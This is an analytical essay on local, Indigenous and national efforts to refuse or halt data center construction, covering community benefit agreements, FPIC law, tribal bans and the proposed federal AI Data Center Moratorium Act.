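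Reddit posts suggest that people object to how officials approve data centers as well as to the data centers themselves. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort 798 posts, of which 31% opposed data centers, 12% favored them and the rest took no stance. Among the opposing posts, 43% centered on water and electricity and 34% on contested approvals and secrecy. Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and the labeling rules counted news of a rejected project as opposition, so the study is better evidence of what people complain about than of how many share those complaints. Lundry reports a similar result from a national poll that OpenAI paid for, in which more voters said their vote was affected by politicians not listening (28%) than by the facilities themselves (23%).

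### Turning a refusal into a contract

In a community benefit agreement, the community's only promise may be not to fight the project. A local government usually signs for the community, but residents' groups can sign instead, and the civil rights organization NAACP offers them a template with annual audits and escalating penalties. A zoning ordinance covers every data center in town, while an agreement covers one project and can be far more specific. Officials interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), which compares ten agreements, said towns need both because a contract can't fix a gap in the zoning code.

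Lancaster's 20-year community benefits agreement is the best known. The developers will pay $20.25 million and may use no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day at each campus. The city can enforce the water limit because it is a specific number. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) finds other clauses much weaker. The developers must "reasonably maximize" rainwater capture, a phrase that leaves a lot of room for dispute in court. Each campus must keep its noise below existing levels, but the two together might exceed them. All the electricity must be "derived from clean energy sources", but the developers can meet this requirement by buying credits, and if they fail to meet it, the most they can lose is a $10 million letter of credit.

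A limit also needs someone independent to check it. In Yorkville, Illinois, a developer's forecast of its water use fell from 500,000 gallons a day to 42,500 over successive revisions, and the city will charge penalties if use passes 71,400 on any day. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) still rates that promise below the one in nearby DeKalb, where city staff read the data center's water meter themselves.

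The community must also be willing and able to act on a breach. Lancaster must give notice and time to fix the problem before it can ask a court for an order. The remedies can include shutting the site down. Columbia Law School warns that a small town may not have the staff or money to take on a large company. Promises to clean up a closed site are almost entirely untested, since several people the Federation of American Scientists interviewed knew of no data center that had ever shut.

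Agreements can be as secret as the deals they are meant to improve. A Lancaster residents' group said it saw the text only two days before the council voted. The Federation of American Scientists needed public records requests to obtain some other agreements, so a town starting to negotiate may not know what neighboring towns won.

At least 100 localities had passed moratoriums by July 2026, but Brookings notes that a pause doesn't affect projects already under way or produce information by itself. Estimates of data centers' effects vary widely because companies keep the data private, so a town that spends its moratorium waiting will know no more when the next developer arrives. Brookings wants officials to use the time to gather data, hold town halls and negotiate agreements, with auditing or reporting requirements once a site is running. It also opposes long bans, so its argument supports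 bargaining much more than keeping projects out.

### Whose consent, and for how long

Some of a data center's harms extend well beyond the town that hosts it. The noise is local, but water taken from a river affects everyone downstream, and Georgia's main rivers are already the subject of disputes between states. Higher electricity costs affect an even wider area. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) cites an independent monitor's estimate that data center demand added $9.3 billion in a year to electricity costs on PJM, the Mid-Atlantic grid. That works out to $300 to $400 per household, although some analysts partly blame PJM's own forecasts.

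If the people who bear a project's harms should decide whether it goes ahead, a town board has a strong claim to decide on land and noise, but a much weaker one to decide for the watershed or for other people's electric bills. Water authorities and state utility commissions should decide those questions, even though giving each of them a veto would make approval harder. Refusing a project is also a poor way to protect a town from higher bills, because if the developer builds elsewhere on the same grid, the town's residents may pay more anyway and get none of the tax revenue.

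Another worry is that the homeowners who fill hearings don't speak for everybody else. In an analysis of local government meetings, 90% of public comments on data centers were negative (Udinmwen, 2026, *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*). In NBC's November exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, so hearings seem to overstate the size of a real majority. Gallup found no meaningful differences in opposition by age, race, education or income, and in Annenberg's survey adults under 30 were the most opposed. The side favoring restrictions won 46 of the 47 local measures on the November ballot, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Those places aren't typical, because many voted only after opponents had organized.

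Rogers and colleagues report that wealthier neighborhoods can often organize fast enough to block a project, while lower-income and minority communities have far less influence and may end up with the noise and traffic. A formal right to refuse is less useful to people who can't spend their evenings at hearings or hire a lawyer.

It is also unclear how far officials may bind future residents. Lancaster's council tightened its data center zoning in July 2026 but let the two campuses go ahead because a former mayor's administration had negotiated the agreement, according to a WGAL report reproduced in *Senate Bill 3* (2026). Governments bind future residents whenever they borrow money, and a developer won't pay $20 million for an approval that the next council can cancel. But the case for holding residents to a deal is much weaker when officials made it in secret. Voters can punish those officials,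 as they did in Warrenton, Virginia, after the council approved an Amazon data center, but by then the developer may have a vested right to build.

A referendum soon after approval would give residents a chance to object without leaving the developer's project in doubt for years. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% of voters rejected the village's deal for two data centers and a gas plant. Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, wanted a similar vote on a 2,614-acre data center zone, but the state's supreme court blocked it, partly because zoning ordinances there aren't subject to referendum.

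## The case for Indigenous consent

Indigenous peoples who want the power to refuse data centers and mines on their land base their claim on having governed themselves there before the present governments existed. Unlike a town's zoning power, the authority they claim does not come from the state.

The claim rests partly on self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own government and path of development. It also rests on treaties. The United States and Canada obtained much of their territory through agreements in which Indigenous nations gave up some land and kept other land, or rights such as hunting and fishing. A project that makes those rights unusable breaks a bargain from which the government still benefits. The third basis is prior title. A people that never sold its land can object as any owner can, and a people that lost its land by force has a grievance that a later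 buyer's deed doesn't settle.

This gives Indigenous nations an argument against being overridden that towns don't have. If the country would gain more than a town loses, overriding the town is at least arguable, because the town is part of a political community that can weigh its members' interests together. An Indigenous nation can answer that it never agreed to let that community outvote it.

US law gives a tribe's decision less weight than supporters of Indigenous consent do. Since *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), courts have let Congress break treaties with tribes by passing an ordinary law. Congress can also override a tribe on its own land, which a state usually can't do.

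### What the law requires

The standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) comes mainly from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 19 covers laws and administrative measures that may affect Indigenous peoples. Article 32 covers projects affecting their "lands or territories and other resources", particularly projects involving minerals or water. Both articles require states to consult the peoples concerned in good faith, through those peoples' own representative institutions, "in order to obtain" their free and informed consent beforehand.

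The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples isn't a treaty and doesn't bind any state by itself. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand voted against it but later endorsed it. In its 2010 endorsement, the United States interpreted free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) as meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, "but not necessarily the agreement of those leaders".

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 32 amounts to a veto. Those who think it doesn't argue that "in order to obtain" makes consent the goal of the talks but leaves open what happens if they fail. They contrast this with the more direct wording of Articles 10 and 29, which forbid relocating a people or storing hazardous materials on its land without its consent. Article 46 also lets states limit the declaration's rights where necessary to protect the rights of others.

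Lawyers on the other side reply that nobody can seek consent in good faith after deciding to go ahead regardless. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, rejected a general veto but argued for a strong presumption that a project should not go ahead without a people's consent if it would have a significant, direct impact on their life or territory. Under that standard, a data center campus that draws heavily on a people's river would probably need their consent, but a small server building at the edge of their territory would not.

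Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a 1989 treaty, binds the countries that ratify it. About two dozen have, mostly in Latin America. Brazil ratified it in 2002, but the United States and Canada never have. Article 6 requires governments to consult peoples about measures that may affect them directly, "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". The ILO interprets this as a duty to negotiate seriously and says it doesn't create a veto. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007). It held that the state must obtain a people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory. Brazil accepts the court's jurisdiction, but the United States and Canada do not.

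In the United States, federal agencies are responsible for consulting tribes. Executive Order 13175, signed in 2000, directs agencies to consult tribes on policies that substantially affect them, but a tribe can't enforce the order in court. Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires an agency, before it funds or permits a project, to consult any tribe that attaches religious or cultural significance to historic places the project might damage, including places far from a reservation. If the agency doesn't, a court can halt the project. The Quechan Tribe, whose reservation lies on the California–Arizona border, won an order in 2010 that stopped a 709-megawatt solar farm for this reason. But an agency that has consulted properly can still approve a project over a tribe's objection.

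Like NEPA, section 106 doesn't cover a data center on private land that needs no federal money or permit. This is a serious gap for peoples whom the government removed from their homelands, such as the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, which lived in Georgia until the 1830s and now has its reservation in Oklahoma. McNeill, a reporter for Mother Jones, describes a data center proposed for Twiggs County, Georgia, that could threaten Muscogee mounds and village sites. Muscogee citizens have also traveled to Coweta County, Georgia, to speak against another project. Unless a federal agency becomes involved, they depend on the goodwill of local officials in a state where they don't vote.

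Canada's duty to consult Indigenous peoples is based on section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. The duty binds the federal and provincial governments whenever they know of a possible right and are considering a decision that might harm it. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Haida Nation* (2004) that companies don't owe the duty, and that its extent depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm. A weak claim may require only notice and a chance to comment, while a strong one can require the government to change its plans. The duty doesn't give a people a veto while its claim is unproven. Once a people has proved title to the land, the government needs its consent or has to justify the intrusion under a demanding legal test. Canadian courts have cancelled approvals when governments consulted badly, so a failure to consult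 properly can delay a project by years.

### What the Cherokee Nation could ban

In the United States, a tribe's power to refuse a project depends much more on who owns the land than on the consultation rules. A tribe can turn down a project on its trust land or on land it owns outright. But federal policy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries broke up many reservations into individual plots, and much of that land passed to outsiders. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that tribes generally can't regulate non-members on land that non-members own, even inside a reservation. One exception covers conduct that threatens a tribe's political integrity, economic security, health or welfare. A tribe might argue that a data center draining a shared aquifer fits that exception, but the Court has since interpreted the exception very narrowly.

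The Cherokee Nation, the largest tribe in the country, asked its citizens about data centers in 2026. A task force set up that February by its principal chief, Chuck Hoskin Jr., surveyed 1,593 citizens through an online portal and presented the Cherokee Nation's *Report on the Impact of Data Centers* (2026) in June. Of those who answered, 64% opposed hyperscale data centers on the reservation, 14% supported them and the rest were unsure. The respondents weren't a random sample, but 73% had used generative AI, which suggests they weren't hostile to the technology itself.

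On August 5 Hoskin banned hyperscale data centers on tribally owned and trust lands. He had sounded more open in July, when he told the New York Times that the Nation didn't want to be "on the sidelines", according to Tribal Business News. The Nation oversees some 62,000 acres of trust land and 5,100 acres of tribal fee land, which it owns outright, according to KGOU's *Cherokee Nation bans hyperscale data centers on tribally owned, trust lands* (2026). The ban covers about 1.5% of the reservation's roughly 4.4 million acres. Hoskin's announcement didn't mention another 46,000 acres of restricted land, which individual citizens typically own but can't freely sell.

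The ban doesn't stop two hyperscale projects under way elsewhere on the reservation, Project Clydesdale near Owasso and Project Mustang in Claremore. Google has run a data center in Pryor, also on the reservation, for years.

The Nation probably gave up little by adopting the ban. Its task force had already concluded that the Nation was unlikely to offer its scarce trust land, which it needs for community buildings, farming and cultural access. It also didn't want to attract developers by acting as a low-tax haven, because the counties and school districts that would lose the revenue serve Cherokee families too. The task force saw more promise in training citizens for skilled jobs at data centers that other people own.

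The Nation won't consider supporting a hyperscale project on the rest of the reservation without "robust" consultation on cultural and natural resources, according to *Cherokee Nation issues data center task force report* from Anadisgoi, the Nation's own news service. A developer that doesn't need the Nation's support can legally ignore this condition, but the Nation has enough influence with state and federal officials to make that risky.

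The Nation also has to find out about a project before it can ask for consultation. Its task force found no reliable way to do this because there is no state or federal register of planned data centers. A new Oklahoma law fines developers of large projects who fail to notify nearby landowners and local officials within 60 days of buying land. That helps, but notice given after a developer owns the site doesn't meet the "prior" part of FPIC.

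### Bans, tribal ownership and the Osage minerals

Tribes disagree about data centers as much as towns do. The director of the National Congress of American Indians, a prominent advocacy group, told the White House in a 2025 letter that tribal lands are "the ideal place" to build AI infrastructure. Carroll (2026) reports in *Native American Tribe Bans Construction of Hyperscale Data Centres* that protesters then interrupted an AI panel at the group's annual conference, chanting "You can't drink data". Most of the table comes from *Data Centers in Indian Country*, a list on the Indigenous law blog Turtle Talk. The Northern Cheyenne entry comes from *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026).

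| Tribe | Choice | Date | Reasons or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscogee (Creek) Nation, Oklahoma | Rejected a data center at Looped Square Ranch | November 2025 | The ranch supports the tribe's food program |
| Seminole Nation of Oklahoma | Unanimous moratorium on generative AI and hyperscale data centers | March 7, 2026 | Also bars discussions with developers while it lasts |
| Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, Michigan | Backed a statewide moratorium | May 19, 2026 | Until the state sets up a tribal consultation process |
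| Northern Cheyenne Tribe, Montana | Unanimous ban on tribal land | October 6, 2026 | Strain on water and possible rises in utility bills |
| Forest County Potawatomi Community, Wisconsin | Owns a commercial data center on trust land in Milwaukee | Opened 2013 | Cost $33 million; sells server space and private cloud services |
| Hoopa Valley Tribe, California | Owns a small data center | Opened July 17, 2026 | Runs the tribe's own broadband network |
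| Colusa Indian Community, California | Planning an AI and energy campus with a company, Strata Expanse | Announced March 2026 | More than 100 megawatts of on-site generation within 18 months |

The tribes that own data centers and those that ban them disagree less than the table might suggest. The Hoopa facility isn't hyperscale, the Potawatomi built theirs long before the AI boom, and only the Colusa project is clearly a bet on AI. Even Krystal Two Bulls, director of Honor the Earth, an Indigenous group that campaigns against data centers, told CALO News that people should distinguish hyperscale sites from smaller ones that let a tribe keep control of its own data. The Northern Cheyenne ban, however, rejects the whole category, including server farms, cloud campuses, cryptocurrency mines and facilities known "by any similar name". The neighboring Apsáalooke, or Crow, had taken no position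 by late October, according to *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause “irreparable harm,” Native activist says* (Ironcloud, 2026).

Owning a project gives a tribe more control than leasing land to a developer. The tribe can share in the profits, and it can change or close the facility later without proving that a developer broke a promise. But the council then has a financial stake in a project it must also regulate, and a tribe that invests heavily can lose a lot of money if demand for AI computing falls.

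The Muscogee administration wanted to rezone the 5,570-acre Looped Square Ranch for a technology park. The tribe raises cattle and processes meat there, and citizens hunt, fish and gather. James Floyd, a former principal chief, objected that the Nation had traditionally held its land in common and given everyone a say in how to use it. The National Council, the tribe's legislature, voted the bill down 11–4. Some opponents fear that the proposal will return with a less controversial site, and they want a full moratorium.

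In February 2026 the city of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, approved a data center on the Osage reservation that Google would operate, with construction due to start in 2027. The developers are still seeking support from the Osage Minerals Council, which manages the oil, gas and other minerals that the Osage Nation kept under nearly 1.5 million acres. Without those mineral rights, the city's approval would normally be enough on land the tribe doesn't own.

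In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against a wind company that had dug foundations on the Osage reservation, crushed the rock and used it to support its turbines. The court held that this counted as mining and required a lease, and in 2023 a judge ordered the turbines removed. Digging alone isn't mining, so a data center builder could avoid needing a lease by not using the rock. The mineral rights therefore give the Osage some leverage but not a veto. The Cherokee task force also mentions a legal challenge over a conservation easement on an 827-acre data center site in Sand Springs, which appears to be the same project.

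Many disputes concern land just outside a reservation. McNeill cites Honor the Earth's count of at least 106 proposed data centers on or near Native lands. The group relies on crowdsourced reports and includes sites up to 30 miles away, so the count shows how many tribes might be affected rather than how many could refuse. In western New York, a $19.46 billion project would border the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's territory, beside an old forest where its citizens hunt and gather medicine. New York's moratorium may delay such projects. In *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back*, Ironcloud (2026) objects that the moratorium gives only "the appearance of accountability" because it doesn't change the structures that let developers bypass tribes. That seems right about consent, since the governor imposed the pause and can lift it.

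### Wonder Valley

In Alberta, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation is using Canada's duty to consult to challenge Wonder Valley, one of the largest data center proposals in the world. The investor Kevin O'Leary announced it in December 2024 as a $70 billion campus that would eventually draw 7.5 gigawatts. The site lies outside the Nation's reserve but inside Treaty 8 territory, where its members hold traplines and treaty rights.

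Alberta has licensed the Municipal District of Greenview to take up to six million cubic meters of water a year from the Smoky River for the project. According to the court record described in *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front* (Walker, 2026), the province decided in November 2024 that it didn't need to consult the Nation, but didn't tell the Nation about the decision. In February 2025, four days after Greenview applied for the licence, the province's Indigenous relations minister told the Nation that nobody had applied. The Nation obtained the decision only after a court ordered disclosure.

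The Nation's chief, Sheldon Sunshine, accuses Alberta of moving the project through a municipality to evade its duties. His concern has a legal basis, because a British Columbia appeal court held in 2012 that cities don't owe the duty to consult. But Alberta issued this licence itself, so it can hardly escape its own duty by pointing to the licence holder.

O'Leary's company tried to have the challenge thrown out because the Nation hadn't named it in the case. A judge refused in August 2026, partly because the company had redacted all but five pages of the 59-page contract it offered as proof of its stake. The company has appealed. Weisberg (2026) reports in *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* that the Nation has also filed two newer cases. One challenges Alberta's decision to exempt the project from an environmental impact assessment. The other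 challenges the province's choice of the lowest level of consultation, which gave the Nation 15 working days to respond to the plans.

The court was due to hear the water case in December 2026. If the Nation wins, Alberta will probably have to consult properly before deciding again, and it could then grant the same licence. The project may also fail for other reasons. *Alberta's 'Wonder Valley' Is Still Just a Thought* (Heer, 2026) quotes a report in The Verge that the project still had no announced tenant and had filed no permit applications with Greenview's planning department. Elsewhere in Alberta, the Woodland Cree First Nation holds 51% of a 650-megawatt data center project it is pursuing at an idle power plant, so the province's First Nations are no more united than US tribes.

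### The Anacé complaint and the UN meeting

A right to consultation doesn't help much if the authorities take no action while a project advances. The Anacé people of Ceará, in northeastern Brazil, have stronger legal protection than the Sturgeon Lake Cree but have so far achieved less. Brazil has ratified Convention 169, which requires its government to consult peoples directly affected by such projects. In 2025 the Anacé asked federal authorities to cancel a $10 billion TikTok data center on land they claim. Their leaders say that officials violated their right to consultation and dismissed their concerns about water. Mongabay, an environmental news outlet, found in July 2026 that the case had made no progress. Roberto Anacé, a leader of the community, said that the project had already divided families.

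Delegates raised disputes like these in July 2026 at a meeting of the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a body that advises the UN Human Rights Council. Indigenous leaders, experts and some government representatives called for data center projects to comply with free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Delegates also asked for a meaningful role in developing and governing AI that affects them, and considered it equally important to stop AI from harvesting Indigenous knowledge without consent. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said large data centers were already putting pressure on Sámi territory. Rochelle Diver of the International Indian Treaty Council urged support for a moratorium on data centers.

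These requests would have quite different effects. A moratorium would stop the Woodland Cree project as well as the TikTok one, while FPIC would let the Woodland Cree go ahead with theirs. "Meaningful participation" is weaker than either because it is closer to consultation than to consent. The expert mechanism can recommend any of them but can't impose them on a state.

### When the council agrees and many members don't

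FPIC is hardest to apply when a people disagrees with its own government. The Quechan Tribe may soon face that problem. Its reservation, Fort Yuma, covers 45,000 acres beside the Colorado River. In spring 2026 the tribal council announced that it might lease nearly 1,000 of them for a 200-megawatt AI data center and a solar farm. Council members fear that online gambling will erode the tribe's casino income, and estimate that profits from selling solar power could pay most adults $480 a month and older members nearly $700.

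Willie White, a former council member who is running for tribal president in December 2026, says more than 150 people came to a special meeting about the plan and almost all of them opposed it. He told inewsource, a nonprofit newsroom in San Diego, that members have too much pride in their land "to ever be desperate for 400 bucks a month". Other members say the council at first denied that there was a project. Opponents have begun trying to recall the president, Jonathan Koteen, who denies wrongdoing and says the council has not signed anything, including nondisclosure agreements. As of June 2026 there was no lease.

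If the council did sign a lease, its signature would legally count as the tribe's consent. The UN declaration requires states to deal with a people's "own representative institutions" but doesn't require a referendum. The Department of the Interior would normally have to approve the lease, but under its rules it must defer to the tribe's judgment of its own interests. Members who objected would find it hard to sue their council in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) that federal courts can't hear most civil rights claims against a tribe. They would have to rely on elections, recalls and tribal courts.

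There is a good argument for leaving the decision with the tribe. If the federal government cancelled a lease because many members disliked it, it would be taking away the tribe's self-government to protect the tribe. A county's approval is generally considered valid even when most residents at the hearing opposed it.

The argument is weaker when members don't accept the council as the right institution to decide. Many tribal constitutions date from the 1930s and follow a model that U.S. federal officials promoted. A developer that can choose which institution to ask will choose the one that agrees. In Canada, the elected councils along the route of the Coastal GasLink pipeline signed agreements with the company, while hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en claimed authority over the territory and refused consent. The company built the pipeline despite their refusal.

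Secrecy is a better reason than opposition to doubt a council's consent. A people can give informed consent through representatives only if those representatives know what they are agreeing to. At Looped Square Ranch, the council members who had to vote didn't know, because the Muscogee administration had signed nondisclosure agreements and couldn't give them details. Dode Barnett, one of those members, voted no largely for that reason and has drafted a bill to bar certain officials from signing such agreements.

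The Quechan council could avoid the same doubt by publishing the draft lease and letting members vote on it. Koteen has promised more community meetings before any decision. If White wins the December election, that may settle the matter first.

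## The case for halting construction until AI is regulated

Supporters of a general halt want construction to stop, even in places that would welcome it, until governments have passed rules for the whole AI industry. They see data centers as the one part of the industry that ordinary people can stop.

Residents of Howell Township, Michigan, have no say over which models a company trains or releases, but they could speak against a developer's request for a zoning change to build a billion-dollar data center there, reportedly for Meta. Over a hundred people did so at a meeting that ran past 2 a.m., and the developer later withdrew the project, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

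Astra Taylor, an organizer who argued for a halt in the Guardian with Saul Levin, calls data centers "local chokepoints". In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, she says "you need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control" and argues that people without a direct line to the president or millions of dollars to spend can influence AI only through protest and disruption.

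A national halt would add to that leverage. Companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, so they have good reason to oppose or delay regulation. Under a moratorium, they couldn't build until Congress passed AI rules, so companies that had lobbied against such rules would need them.

The weak point is that Congress could repeal the moratorium with one short bill, and companies would much prefer that. The leverage would last only while enough voters insisted on the halt, and they might insist less once they had won it. Taylor Frazier McCollum, who campaigned for a six-month moratorium in Prince George's County, Maryland, told Ruddock (2025, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*) that many people felt "the battle is over" once it passed.

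### Who wants a halt

Environmental groups organized first. Food & Water Watch, a US campaign group, called for a nationwide moratorium in October 2025. One of its directors told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea out of hand. By December, more than 230 groups had signed Food & Water Watch's letter to Congress, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025).

The signatories warn that if the number of data centers triples in five years, the centers will use as much electricity as about 30 million households. They give a similar figure for water use, which critics accuse the movement of exaggerating. They also blame data centers for much of a 21.3% rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024. They list job losses from AI last.

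More than 520 organizations signed a second letter in June 2026, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). They asked for a halt only to hyperscale data centers. Strict rules on power, water and pollution might satisfy many of these groups, though Food & Water Watch's organizing director questions whether the industry can operate responsibly at all.

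Left-wing critics of corporate power care more about who controls AI. They think even a quiet data center that runs on solar power and recycled water would strengthen a handful of very rich companies. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes a moratorium as "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control over AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis but doesn't call for a halt. It argues that data centers have become a proxy for AI because they are its most visible part.

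Other supporters fear that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. About 200 people joined a protest in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, which Understanding AI describes as the largest AI safety protest in US history. The organizers wanted each AI company to agree to pause if all the others did. That demand had little to do with data center construction, but they were excited to have Senator Bernie Sanders's support.

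### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, wrote a bill with something in it for each of these groups. Under the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a site counts as an AI data center if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment typical of AI. Such equipment means either at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack or liquid cooling that reaches individual components. Connected sites with the same owner count as one, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting a 60-megawatt campus into four buildings.

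The power threshold is less than half the 50 megawatts in New York's order. The "at scale" test is much vaguer because the bill doesn't define the phrase, so a 5-megawatt site might qualify.

Under the bill, existing data centers could keep running, but companies couldn't upgrade them and would have to stop work on half-built sites. The bill doesn't define "upgrading". That could matter a great deal, because a company allowed to put new chips in its old buildings could keep adding compute. The bill counts server racks as part of a data center, which suggests that replacing them would be an upgrade.

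The pause has no end date. To end it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly terminate it and ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, partly through policies to prevent job displacement;
- new data centers don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
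- new data centers create union jobs and receive no government subsidies;
- affected communities can approve or reject each new data center.

Some of these conditions are close to impossible to meet if read literally, since almost any large building does some harm to the environment. But Congress would decide whether it had met them, and a later Congress could ignore them.

The last condition would give communities the power that supporters of local control want. But during the halt, a town that wanted a data center couldn't build one. The halt would probably also stop the Colusa Indian Community's planned AI campus in California, whatever the tribe wanted.

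The bill would also make the Department of Energy publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's water and energy use, noise, emissions, jobs and agreements with governments. The department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check the figures. Congress could pass the reporting requirement separately from the rest of the bill, and it would help towns that now have to negotiate without this information.

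To stop AI companies from building abroad instead, the bill bans exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would at first cover most of the world. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) predicts that the ban will "stop a global race". That is too optimistic, because China could still use chips that its own companies design and make. The bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as open to slowing down, but both made that conditional on other countries doing the same.

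### The bill's progress in Congress

Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. By the end of August, the House bill had 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, also a Democrat, said a moratorium "would be idiocy" (VTDigger, 2026).

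The most important convert to halting construction is Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who endorsed a national moratorium in June. By July he was using the idea mainly as a threat. He told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that federal pollution rules, siting standards and protections for electricity customers would come first, and that a moratorium was a real possibility if those failed.

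This is a more realistic use of leverage than the bill itself, because a threat can work even if the bill never passes. But Pallone would use the threat to get rules for data centers, and an AI company could follow all of them and still release a model that no regulator had reviewed.

Congress's response to the backlash has so far had the same limitation, since it addresses electricity costs rather than AI. In July, Pallone's committee unanimously approved a fairly modest bill on who pays for the electricity infrastructure that data centers need. Republicans hoped the bill would show voters that they were listening.

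Democratic leaders have avoided endorsing a moratorium. Chuck Schumer told union leaders in July that Senate Democrats "have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" Unions are part of the difficulty because many want the construction work. One Democrat compared the split to the fight over the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which also divided unions from environmentalists, according to Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*.

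The November elections put some of the bill's supporters in a stronger position. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that on November 17, Reps. Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor, and Chellie Pingree joined two incoming House members in calling for its passage. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, and Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department. *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce until January, remains firmly opposed. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Trump would almost certainly veto it.

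### Why not leave it to towns and states?

AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for national action. A town that refuses a data center can still face higher electricity bills if it shares a grid with one, and the developer may choose a neighboring district with weaker rules. AI Now cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved just across the state line, where it affects the same people's air and water.

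Like AI Now, supporters of overriding local refusals want a higher level of government to decide, but they emphasize the benefits to people outside the county, while AI Now emphasizes the harms. AI Now's proposal leaves more power with local governments, because towns, states and utility commissions could write their own rules during a time-limited halt, and Congress would promise not to preempt them. AI Now cites the Sanders bill as a strong example, but the bill has no time limit and does not include that promise.

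### The objection from the left

Holly Buck, an environment professor at the University at Buffalo, thinks a moratorium would be a "massive strategic blunder for the Left". Buck argues in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* that it would probably worsen the concentration of wealth its supporters want to stop. Buck also expects it to push environmental harms into places with weaker government and fewer safeguards. Buck would rather regulate AI as a public utility.

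The worry about wealth is plausible, because if nobody can build new data centers, the existing ones become more valuable and new companies will struggle to compete with their owners. The bill's export ban partly addresses the worry about moving harms abroad, at least for data centers that depend on US hardware.

Taylor replies that democratic control needs leverage. Congress is unlikely to turn some of the world's richest companies into public utilities just because it would be a good idea, particularly when those companies can spend heavily on elections. Brookings reports that one industry-backed political fund started with $140 million. This is a good answer to anyone who offers public control as a substitute for a political fight, but it doesn't address the worry about concentration, which gets more serious the longer a halt lasts.

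Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) treats opposition to data centers as a starting point and calls for state regulation, publicly controlled AI systems and taxes on AI computation. A tax would let the public share in AI's profits without stopping new companies from building, though Congress would still need a reason to pass it.

### The dispute among AI safety advocates

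People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about whether to join the campaign. When Sanders announced the bill, some argued that even a year-long freeze would delay frontier AI by a few months at most, because existing data centers would keep running and companies would use the time to get more out of their chips and secure power for later construction. These critics also expected industry lobbying to end the freeze early. They preferred an international treaty against building superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring data centers to enforce it.

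The best reply is that a few months could be valuable if governments used them to write rules. The leverage argument depends only on companies being willing to accept regulation in order to build, so it could hold even if a halt didn't slow AI much.

Skeptics similarly argue that local zoning is a poor way to govern AI. Housing restrictions drive out poorer people because richer ones can pay more, and AI companies can pay more than almost anybody. They can also build far from their customers or put servers in an existing building, though the latter is difficult because an ordinary warehouse doesn't have 100 megawatts of power. The rest of the objection is strong against a county ban but much weaker against a national one, because companies couldn't avoid it by moving to a neighboring county.

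Masley, a blogger who worries about AI risk but often disputes claims about data centers' environmental harm, doubts that anything short of a national moratorium with strong export controls would slow AI much. The Sanders bill includes both measures.

The disagreement about allies is harder to settle. Critics of the campaign fear that it will tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments and to one party, and that Republicans will then dismiss later proposals for compute governance as left-wing environmentalism. Masley adds that voters may come to see a data center ban as the toughest position on AI. Politicians could then take credit for dealing with AI by supporting a ban, and voters might see less need to regulate the models. He also notes that when Heatmap asked people why they opposed data centers, very few mentioned anything like AI safety.

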